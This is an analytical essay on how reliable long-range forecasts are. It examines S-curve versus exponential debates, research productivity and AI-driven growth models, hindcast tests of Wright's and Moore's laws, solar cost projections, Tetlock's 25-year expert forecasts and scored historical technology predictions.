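| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 12 | 80 | 288 | 403 |

At time 4, a tenfold difference in the ceiling makes a difference of about 6% in the data, which ordinary measurement error could hide. By time 12, the technology with the low ceiling has nearly finished growing and the other is more than three times as large. Almost any high ceiling gives an excellent fit to the data up to time 4. By the time a forecaster can see where the ceiling is, much of the growth she wanted to predict has already happened.

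An S-curve that has reached 13% of its ceiling is exactly 13% below the exponential it initially followed, and one that has reached half its ceiling is 50% below. Modis thinks most people would see the difference at 13%. He concludes that a trend that still looks exponential must have at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it.

That is a minimum, but Modis needs a maximum to rule out the singularity. He gets one by assuming that a process cannot seriously affect society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size, much as a tree seedling may be eaten by rabbits before it grows. In his examples (American oil production, Moore's law and world population), he places the moment of serious impact at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. That would leave at most a 14-fold increase, which he thinks would not be alarming.

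Moore's law is a bad example for Modis, who argued in 2012 that the number of transistors on a microprocessor had less than an eightfold increase left. The newest chip he considered had about 3 billion, so his ceiling was below 25 billion. Personal computers had already changed office work by 1993, when Intel's Pentium had about 3 million transistors, or roughly 0.01% of that ceiling. The ceiling was also too low, since Apple was selling a laptop chip with 92 billion transistors by 2023. Oil is a bad example for him too, because his curve had American output continuing to fall, but fracking has raised it to record levels.

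Kurzweil has no good estimate of the ceiling either. He accepts that exponential growth must end but puts the end well after the singularity. His argument also doesn't require endless growth. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he was thinking of the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can hardly see, and not of a point where anything becomes infinite. So even if Modis is right that nothing grows exponentially forever, that doesn't refute Kurzweil. They disagree about how far away the ceiling is, which nobody can work out from data that still fit an exponential.

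Modis has a stronger case where a trend has visibly begun to bend. He found that a logistic fitted the history of American GDP about three times better than an exponential, by a standard measure of fit. He also fairly criticizes Kurzweil for relying on the correlation between the data and his curve, which is high for almost any two rising lines. But an exponential is a logistic with a very distant ceiling, so a logistic can always fit past data at least as well. A close fit to the past also does not guarantee a good forecast.

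Modis also calculated that if Kurzweil's exponential pattern held, 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the entire 20th century. Whether it did depends on what counts as a milestone, but few people would say that 2025 had more of them than the century that produced antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the computer.

His own best-known forecast also failed. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) observed that growth in internet use was slowing everywhere and concluded that the boom years were over. At the time, 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of everyone else were online. He expected American use to level off at about 72%. In 2012 he wrote that the United States had reached this ceiling and that the European Union should not rise much above 67%. But according to Our World in Data, 76% of Americans were online in 2016, as were 81% of people in Spain, 86% in France and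 97% in Denmark and Norway. By 2025, Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92% and still rising.

Modis was right about the shape of the curve. A share of the population can't exceed 100%, and extending the exponential growth of the 1990s would have produced a far worse forecast. But he put the ceiling about 20 percentage points too low. A likely reason is that smartphones gave people without a computer another way to get online. If so, a new S-curve began on top of the old one, as Kurzweil would expect. Modis had warned that the forecast was notional and that later data could change the curve.

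Technology as a whole has no known maximum, unlike a percentage. Fisher and Severini object that fitting an S-curve to all of history assumes what the model is supposed to explain. Fitting an exponential instead requires an equally large assumption.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists can measure some of the causes in their version of this dispute. The growth rate of a technology equals the amount of research multiplied by research productivity, the progress each unit of research produces. Fisher and Severini draw on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling in many fields, including agriculture and medicine. It halved about every 13 years in the American economy as a whole.

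At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. Chip companies hired enough researchers to manage something like this for decades. Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini take the falling productivity of research as a sign that technology may slow down, but that would happen only if research effort stopped growing fast enough to compensate. That seems likely if all the researchers are human, since their number can't outgrow the population indefinitely.

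AI could change this by doing research itself. Fisher and Severini mention several economists, among them Tom Davidson, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who think AI may transform productivity in the coming decades, especially if someone builds AGI. A much simplified model shows what matters. Let A be the level of technology, and let

growth rate of A = c × A^(γ − β)

Here c is the initial growth rate if A starts at 1. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and γ measures how strongly better technology adds to research effort, for example by supplying more and better AI researchers. If β is larger than γ, growth slows. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If γ is larger, growth keeps speeding up.

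Suppose growth starts at 5% a year. If γ − β is −0.5, 0 or 0.5, technology reaches 1.21, 1.22 or 1.23 times its starting level after four years, and 3.1, 4.5 or 16 times after 30. (With 0.5, the formula gives an infinite level in year 40, so the model must stop applying before then.) Four years of growth figures would be almost useless for telling these three cases apart, just as early data were for finding the ceiling of an S-curve.

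But the economists have an advantage over Modis and Kurzweil, because they can study β and γ separately. Bloom and colleagues' 2020 paper provides evidence about β. That evidence isn't enough to decide the matter, because it comes from research done by people and is compatible with any value of γ. But others can measure how much AI adds to research without waiting 30 years to see which way the curve bends. This is what weak skeptics mean by improving a model.

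Bottlenecks could keep γ low. Fisher and Severini cite work by Acemoglu and colleagues suggesting that slow innovation in one sector holds back others that depend on it. Research has bottlenecks too. If clinical trials took a fifth of the time needed to develop a drug, and AI made everything else instantaneous but didn't speed up the trials, development would be only five times as fast. Predicting how long such bottlenecks will last also requires a long-term forecast, but it is narrower than a forecast about the course of history, and people can check parts of it.

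### Testing forecasts of cost

To improve a forecasting method, people have to find out how wrong it has been. They can do this without waiting by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data from before some past year and comparing it with what happened next.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for 62 technologies, most of them in chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They had 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each technology, and they tested six proposed laws of progress. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. Economists often explain this as learning by doing.

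Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because the production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially. If total production doubles every three years, a cost that falls 20% with each doubling also falls 20% every three years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

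The laws still have different implications for policy. Under Wright's law, a government that buys more solar panels makes them cheaper sooner, while under Moore's law buying more doesn't speed up the fall in price, so the government might as well wait. To tell which law is right, researchers need cases where production did not grow exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues had too few of them.

Given these results, weak skeptics should be cautious about how much a better model can improve forecasts. Forecast accuracy varied only about a tenth as much between laws as between technologies. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed combining Wright's and Moore's laws. His version fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison, probably because its extra parameter had led it to fit noise. Comparing the fit of a logistic curve with that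 of an exponential carries the same risk.

### How error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked whether forecasters can know in advance how large their errors will be. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a constant amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new, higher level instead of returning to a fixed trend line.

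A forecaster doesn't know μ, so she estimates it as the average change over the last m years and assumes that the same rate will continue. After τ years, her error is

error = τ × (μ − her estimate of μ) + the sum of τ new shocks

The variance of each shock is K². Variances of independent shocks add up, so the new shocks contribute τK². Her estimate of μ is an average of m changes and has a variance of K²/m. She multiplies that estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so it contributes τ²K²/m. The past shocks that distorted her estimate are independent of the future ones, and the total is therefore

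variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With 20 years of data, the bracket is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25 at a horizon of 5 years and 20 + 400/20 = 40 at a horizon of 20 years. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so quadrupling the horizon multiplies it by about 2.5, from 2.5K to about 6.3K. Misjudging the rate accounts for a fifth of the variance at 5 years, half at 20 years, and more at longer horizons. New shocks account for the rest.

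For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. Given these values and 20 years of data, the best forecast for 5 years ahead is 61% of today's cost, with a 95% range from 29% to 126%. For 20 years ahead, it is 14%, with a range from 2% to 87%. The 20-year range is far wider relative to the forecast, so the cost is less certain. But a fall in cost is more likely, because a steady trend has more time to outweigh the shocks. The chance that modules will cost more than they do today is about 9% at 5 years and 2% at 20.

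This simple version understates forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, whose costs fell at rates ranging from about 1% a year for carbon black, a pigment, to about 57% a year for DNA sequencing. They made 6,391 hindcasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each using only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon. In the solar example, the same correction raises the chance that the cost will be higher than today's to about 15% at 5 years and 6% at 20.

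Whether such a forecast does much better than guessing depends on how much data the forecaster has. One simple guess is that solar modules will cost the same in 20 years as they do now. Under the corrected model, the typical error of this guess on the logarithmic scale is about 1.7 times that of a forecast that extends a 20-year trend, but barely 1.1 times that of one that extends a five-year trend. Longer records also helped in Farmer and Lafond's tests, where errors kept shrinking as they extended the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, the most they could use without losing more than two-thirds of the technologies.

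The hindcasts partly address the skeptic's suspicion that Moore's law looks dependable only in hindsight. Trends occasionally broke, in several clear cases, and the results include the errors those breaks caused. But the selection of technologies still involved some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear power, because they showed no significant improvement over their whole record, which nobody forecasting at the time could have seen. This rule might have excluded a technology that improved for ten years and then got worse, which is the kind of case that worries a skeptic.

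There is also less evidence at long horizons, because few technologies have long enough records. Beyond 11 years, there were signs that progress was a little slower than forecast, as Modis would expect if the curves were starting to bend. At shorter horizons, Farmer and Lafond could not tell whether the difference was more than chance.

They also used the method to forecast future costs, and from data up to 2013 they estimated a probability of about 5% that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024, modules cost less than a quarter of their 2013 price.

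### Solar power and other energy forecasts

The models that governments consulted about solar power did much worse. Integrated assessment models simulate the economy and the energy system together, and their results inform the UN's climate panel. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections from such models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a system in 2020 would have cost 77% of its 2010 price, but the actual figure was about 20%.

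Modellers call such numbers projections because they don't mean them as forecasts, but people planning energy policy still had to use them. Many of the models already contained Wright's law, but the modellers had added restrictions, such as a floor below which the cost of solar power could never fall. Real costs fell below one floor after another. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for the floors and left them out of their own model. Modis had made a similar mistake about internet use. Solar panels can only get so cheap and only so many people can go online, but in both cases forecasters put the limit close to the level at the time without good evidence of where it was.

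Way and colleagues then tested a version of Wright's law that gives a range of probable costs. For solar power, wind power and batteries, most of the later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, were less accurate because the record was short and erratic. These tests were easier than real forecasting in one respect, because Way and colleagues gave the model the number of solar panels and turbines that people later installed, which someone forecasting in 2000 would have had to predict as well.

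Expert judgement did worse than simple models at forecasting the costs of energy technologies. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested past forecasts for six technologies against their costs in 2019. The ranges from Wright's and Moore's laws contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector.

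If so, the six technologies amount to fewer than six independent tests, since the same policies affected several of them. Co-author Laura Diaz Anadon cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the results cover one period and a group of related technologies. The error formula has the same weakness because it allows for shocks to only one technology at a time. A forecaster who adds up forecasts for solar power, wind and batteries will be too confident if one event can disrupt all of them. Even so, *Clean technology cost projections* reports that the pessimism has continued, with many projections still too high, especially for solar power and batteries.

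Rapid improvement is also unusual. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted cost of the vast majority of technologies has stayed roughly constant. Fossil fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better extraction methods have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Policymakers can use knowledge of whether a technology is improving rapidly, and for many technologies "about the same as now" would have been a good long-range cost forecast.

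Way and colleagues note that the costs of technologies that do improve can be predictable even when the innovations behind them are not. Solar power, like Moore's law, is therefore a counterexample to Popper's argument.

New technologies are harder to forecast because they have no trend to extend. Sievert and colleagues published a method in 2024 that partly gets around this. They ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much customers need it adapted to each site, rather than what it will cost. Then they look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar features. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that when they checked the method against the history of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The check covered only three technologies, all successful,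 and their histories were known when Sievert and colleagues designed it. But the method at least gives forecasters a way to choose a reference class.

Some current forecasts will provide a harder test. *From Sputnik to Starship* applies Wright's law to space launches and forecasts that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from roughly $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of this decade and $300 in 2040. This assumes that the mass sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, as it has since 2010. The cost curve became steeper around 2010, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the steeper slope lasts. In 2040, anyone will be able to check how large the error was and whether it came from the cost curve or the assumed growth.

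### What a cost curve leaves out

A strong skeptic can accept all of these results and reply that the methods forecast the cost of technologies that already exist, whereas people who worry about the long term mostly want to know about things that do not exist yet. Nobody could have extended the price trend of transistors in 1940, because there were no transistors, and nobody can extend the price trend of AGI now.

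Even for a technology that has just come on the market, forecasters may not know which model to use. *The structure of technological learning* found that different defensible models of electrolyser costs gave materially different forecasts, even with the same rate of learning. A modeller has to decide, for instance, whether manufacturers in one region learn from what those in another build. Farmer and Lafond's formula accounts for random shocks and a misjudged rate, but it assumes that the forecaster has the right kind of model. When the model may be wrong, the true range of outcomes is wider than the formula gives, by an unknown amount.

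A weak skeptic can answer part of this by tracking what a technology does rather than a particular device. The cost of a calculation fell as engineers moved from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes and then to transistors. Someone who extended that trend from 1940 could have foreseen cheap computing without foreseeing the transistor. Forecasters have extended measures of AI performance in the same way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that forecasters used chess ratings to predict correctly that a machine would overtake the best human player in 1997. This method works when a new technology does an old job better, but not when it does something nobody has measured before.

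The skeptic's point about social effects is harder to answer. For example, Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost of solar modules, but they also extrapolated the growth of solar power and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, though they warned that they had no good error estimates for this figure. In 2024, solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and most energy use is not electric. The cost of the modules fell as expected, but how much solar power people use also depends on grids, storage, planning rules and what is already built. A forecaster has to predict each of these separately, and most have no long record of steady improvement.

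Researchers are trying to forecast adoption more carefully. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* covers eight technologies, including heat pumps and electric cars, in 39 countries. It produces up to 72 projections for each technology in each country and checks them with hindcasts. People can count adoption, but attempts to apply the laws to broader kinds of progress have gone less well. *Technological knowledge progress* applies them to the technological knowledge of 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017. Laws that gave almost the same answer for product costs give different answers here. Under one, knowledge doubles in a little over five years, while under Wright's law slow learning delays the doubling by 18 years.

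The record supports long-term forecasting of things that people have long measured in units that stay the same. Even television sets don't fully meet this condition, since a set today does far more than one from 1960. Work, privacy and military power meet it much less well, and forecasters have had to rely mainly on judgement for questions about them.

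## How accurate long-range expert forecasts have been

Forecasters who have no long record of prices or performance to extrapolate from must rely on judgement. Strong skeptics expect judgements about ten or more years ahead to be no better than guessing, while meliorists expect them to be somewhat better on some subjects. Few researchers have tested this, because they must either wait decades for the answers or find old forecasts made for other purposes.

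### Tetlock's 2005 study

People who argue against long-range forecasting most often cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book. Tetlock asked specialists in politics and economics to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a governing party would keep its majority or that a country's growth would speed up. In a later book with Dan Gardner, he wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Many readers have concluded that experts know nothing about events more than five years away.

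The scores don't support that conclusion. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy reprinted them with the 2019 review of the evidence that Muehlhauser wrote for it. The experts' resolution, which would be zero by pure chance, was 0.027 for forecasts of one or two years and 0.021 for longer ones. By Tetlock's own conversion, they predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes over the shorter period and 13% over the longer one. Their calibration was nearly the same for longer forecasts, and the non-experts' calibration was slightly better.

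In Tetlock's study, specialists struggled to outdo people from other fields, or to beat a simple extrapolation of base rates, when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. These results are weak even at short range, and skeptics can fairly cite them. But the "longer" forecasts mostly covered three to five years, and only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock did his analysis. Tetlock and colleagues have since written that the study contained no data bearing directly on whether forecasting is futile beyond that range.

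Tetlock's better-known forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project, is even less informative about long-range accuracy, since most of its forecasts looked one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were roughly no better than chance at picking the correct side. The best performers, the "superforecasters", did much better, and they were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their skill fading fairly slowly over longer periods. It is also compatible with their skill collapsing in the third year, because the data stop after about 375 days.

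### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked some much longer-range questions, though they were a low priority. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list, and also estimated the chances of 40 border changes and secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored the forecasts.

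They compared specialists with well-educated non-specialists. Four people in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group counted as specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine in the 1997 group as specialists in secession and border disputes. They also compared both with two mechanical forecasts. One always says that nothing will change. The other gives every country the frequency with which such events actually occurred over the period, which nobody could have known in advance, so it is a demanding standard. The average Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

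| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Non-specialists | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

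On nuclear weapons, the specialists did better, with an overall average score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the non-specialists (lower is better). Most of their advantage came from telling likely candidates from unlikely ones. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, while the non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists were also wrong less often when they put a country above 50%, at 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-specialists.

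On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the non-specialists 0.092, a difference too small to mean anything. The forecasters' error also grew about 2.5 times as fast with each added year on borders as on nuclear weapons.

Brier scores can rise over longer horizons even when skill isn't fading, because more countries change over 25 years than over five, which makes the questions harder for everyone. Even the base-rate forecast got worse by about 0.08 in both subjects. A fairer measure is how much of the base-rate forecast's error people removed. On nuclear weapons, specialists removed about two-thirds of it at 10 years and half at 25. On borders, both groups removed about a third at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth at 25. Although these fractions are rough because they come from rounded scores, they suggest that by 25 years judgement had lost most of its value on borders but not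 on nuclear weapons.

Like the experts, the non-specialists beat the base rate on both subjects at 10 and 25 years. Their results also count against the feasibility claim, which holds that forecasts this far ahead are no better than guesses.

A skeptic's best explanation for the specialists' lead is luck, which is worth considering because the study is small. All five positive outcomes at 25 years come from India, Pakistan and North Korea, with the last two counted twice because Tetlock asked both groups about them. The significance tests still treat 126 combinations of country, survey and horizon as separate observations, which makes the specialists' lead look more secure than it is.

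Still, at least one participant was right for sensible reasons. In 1997 this forecaster wrote that many states could build nuclear weapons but that powerful forces deterred them, and that South Asia and North Korea were the main concerns. The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think, based on the pattern of forecasts, that most of the specialists reasoned this way and that outsiders did not.

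Skeptics can also object that many of the questions were easy, since attentive newspaper readers could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists still did better on the hard cases alone. This reply is unconvincing under their narrowest definition of a hard case, which covers only the three countries that went nuclear, because anyone who gave every country a high probability would do well on that list. The reply is stronger when they add Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, where high probabilities would have been mistakes.

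The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so they rounded small probabilities to 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. They spent roughly a minute on each country. The paper also concedes that any predictability it found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

The specialists could have scored worse than the others in a less peaceful period. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73. One outcome is not enough to tell whether 5% was the better estimate or the world was lucky.

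The study also bears on whether people can improve such forecasts. If an event has the same probability f of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the risk stays constant, a 10% risk over five years becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over 25 years. Most people who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more gave 25-year risks lower than this formula implies. Training could correct that error but might not have made these forecasts more accurate, because their 25-year forecasts were slightly too low on borders but already too high on nuclear weapons. Averaging many people's forecasts is a safer remedy. The average was more accurate than most of the individuals, and averaging helped most at 25 years.

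It is uncertain how far any of this applies to technology. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Predicting "no change" works fairly well for national borders but poorly for computers. The participants also received a list of countries and knew what a nuclear weapon was, because the first had exploded in 1945. Someone in 1988 forecasting the technology of 2013 would have had to think of the smartphone before giving it a probability.

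Technology may in one respect be easier to forecast than politics. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the spread of nuclear weapons was more predictable than changes to borders because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what causes secession. If they are right, expert forecasts should be most accurate for technologies whose science is already settled, where the main question is who will pay to build them.

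### Scoring old forecasts of technology

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the field made no difference. People were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies themselves. Similarly, the forecasters of solar power were right about the price of modules but wrong about solar's share of energy.

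In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts got an average rating in the top two grades. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the highest rated. Mining with nuclear explosives and human hibernation for months or years were near the bottom.

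Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list, which he takes to mean that they expected about that many to come true. Someone who gave each item 90% and was right about 45 of the 100 would have a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or about 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

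That shows poor calibration, but it doesn't show that the list was worthless. Getting 45 right was impressive if most engineers in 1967 would have expected only ten of these innovations by 2000, but Kahn and Wiener added nothing if those engineers would have expected the same 45. We can't tell which is closer to the truth because nobody polled the engineers at the time.

### Does accuracy fall with distance?

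Two studies by the same consultancy reached conflicting results on how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon. In the earlier one, Fye and colleagues (2013) checked about 300 technology forecasts. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38% of these forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and 14% at longer ones, the kind of decline a strong skeptic would expect.

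Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up study of forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy and natural resources as well as technology. Under the same 30% rule, 34% of the ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 37% of those for more than 20 years. Technology forecasts also succeeded 37% of the time, well over twice the rate Fye and colleagues had found for forecasts beyond ten years.

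Forecasters' skill may have faded with distance even though their success rate held steady, because the 30% rule is more lenient for longer-range forecasts. A ten-year forecast succeeds if the event falls within a window of seven calendar years, and the window for a 25-year forecast is 15 years. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. Under the same assumption, a guess has about a 12% chance at ten years and about 25% at 25 years. Forecasters therefore beat guessing by roughly 22 percentage points at ten years, but by perhaps 12 at the longest horizons. The 59-year span is arbitrary, however, and a different one would change both margins.

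Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, while those that relied on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, below the estimate for guessing. Simple models also beat experts at forecasting energy costs. But almost all the expert forecasts behind the 17% figure came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the figure may reflect that report more than the method.

Mullins concludes that every method did better than an uninformed guess, but the statistics don't support this for expert opinion. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, then tested for strong evidence against that assumption. There was none for expert opinion, which shows only that the experts were not detectably worse than chance. There is much stronger evidence that forecasts based on numerical trends beat guessing, because they scored far above the 21% expected from chance.

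### Weapons forecast for 2020

Kott and Perconti report by far the highest accuracy. They collected 81 forecasts of the military technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Between four and ten members of a panel of ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti conclude that long-range technology forecasts can be accurate enough to guide research spending.

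Much of the gap between 0.76 and 14% comes from how the forecasts were scored. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near a predicted date. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by 2020, in any developed country, as a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. A weapon that arrived in 1999 therefore counted as a full success. They also scored the forecasts in 2018, two years before some of them were due.

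They also simplified the forecasts. If an author had written that a technology might be available given enough progress in research, they changed this to a statement that it would be available. This is unfair to a cautious author whose technology never arrived, but gives full credit to one whose technology did. It also removes any information about confidence. The list even includes opposing forecasts, that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and that no aircraft would carry laser weapons, so someone was likely to get credit either way.

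More seriously, Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not look for important technologies that the forecasters had missed. An army that spends money on what its forecasters predict also needs to know what they missed. Without such cases, or a list of weapons that the forecasters thought would not appear, nobody can measure the forecasters' resolution. The score of 0.76 may just be the base rate at which weapons that experts discuss in one decade exist as prototypes 25 years later.

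Their comparison between kinds of technology is more informative, because the same panel scored all the forecasts by the same rule. Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about vehicles, protection and weapons with physical effects averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar pattern in the 1967 list, where about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. He suggested that computing and communication had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for long enough by 1967 that forecasters could see the trend. If so, some of what looks like good judgement is the extension of existing trends, which may not help forecasters with a technology that has no trend to extend.

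### Why hit rates reveal so little

In 2019, Muehlhauser tried to learn from studies of forecasting accuracy how far to trust long-range forecasts, but mostly gave up. He found no study that covered a large and varied set of forecasts of ten years or more and was free of serious flaws.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score as right or wrong. One forecast from 1964 was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. A computer that wins at chess or one that passes intelligence tests but can do nothing else might qualify. Another forecast from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so that forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

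Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources gave figures for other years and did not settle what counts as a city. The forecasts that can be checked are probably not typical. Mullins could not check about 43% of the forecasts that had seemed clear enough to assess, and no one knows whether those were more or less accurate than the rest.

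The old forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated, having claimed 50% confidence, or badly overconfident, having claimed 90%. No one recorded what an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time, so it is usually impossible to tell whether a correct forecast was difficult or obvious. Few of the forecasters had much reason to try hard, since even the most prominent exercises had no apparent plan to check the results.

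The study that Muehlhauser commissioned shows how the scoring of forecasts can go wrong. Open Philanthropy published a list of the study's problems, most of which arose because Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 correctly described the network of antennas that NASA would have in 1985, but Mullins counted it as a failure because the network had already existed in 1972. Another, from 1978, put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2% in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but Mullins counted this forecast as a failure too because the share had reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early for the 30% rule. The method also didn't suit a forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, since that forecast gave no date of arrival.

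These faults make the measured success rates unreliable, but not clearly too high or too low. The antenna forecast should have counted as a success. But many of the checkable forecasts in these documents concern things that change slowly, like population, and success on those reveals little about new technology. Both the 14% a skeptic might quote and the 0.76 an optimist might quote depend mainly on how the forecasts were scored.

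### Science fiction writers and futurists

Skeptics often argue informally that past attempts to foresee the distant future look foolish, so present ones probably will too. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, tested this argument on predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because anyone had praised their predictions. Most of the predictions he considered looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got about half of his right, including some that Karnofsky thought were far from obvious. Clarke was right about as often, though his successes were less impressive, and Heinlein got about 35% right.

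Karnofsky admitted that he had no clear benchmark for "fine" and was making a judgement call. The marks were also open to dispute. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that an electronic "brain" would use a giant radar net to control all aircraft across a continent. The markers at first counted this as correct, apparently because aircraft have autopilots, but agreed to call it ambiguous after a reader pointed out that no central computer flies them.

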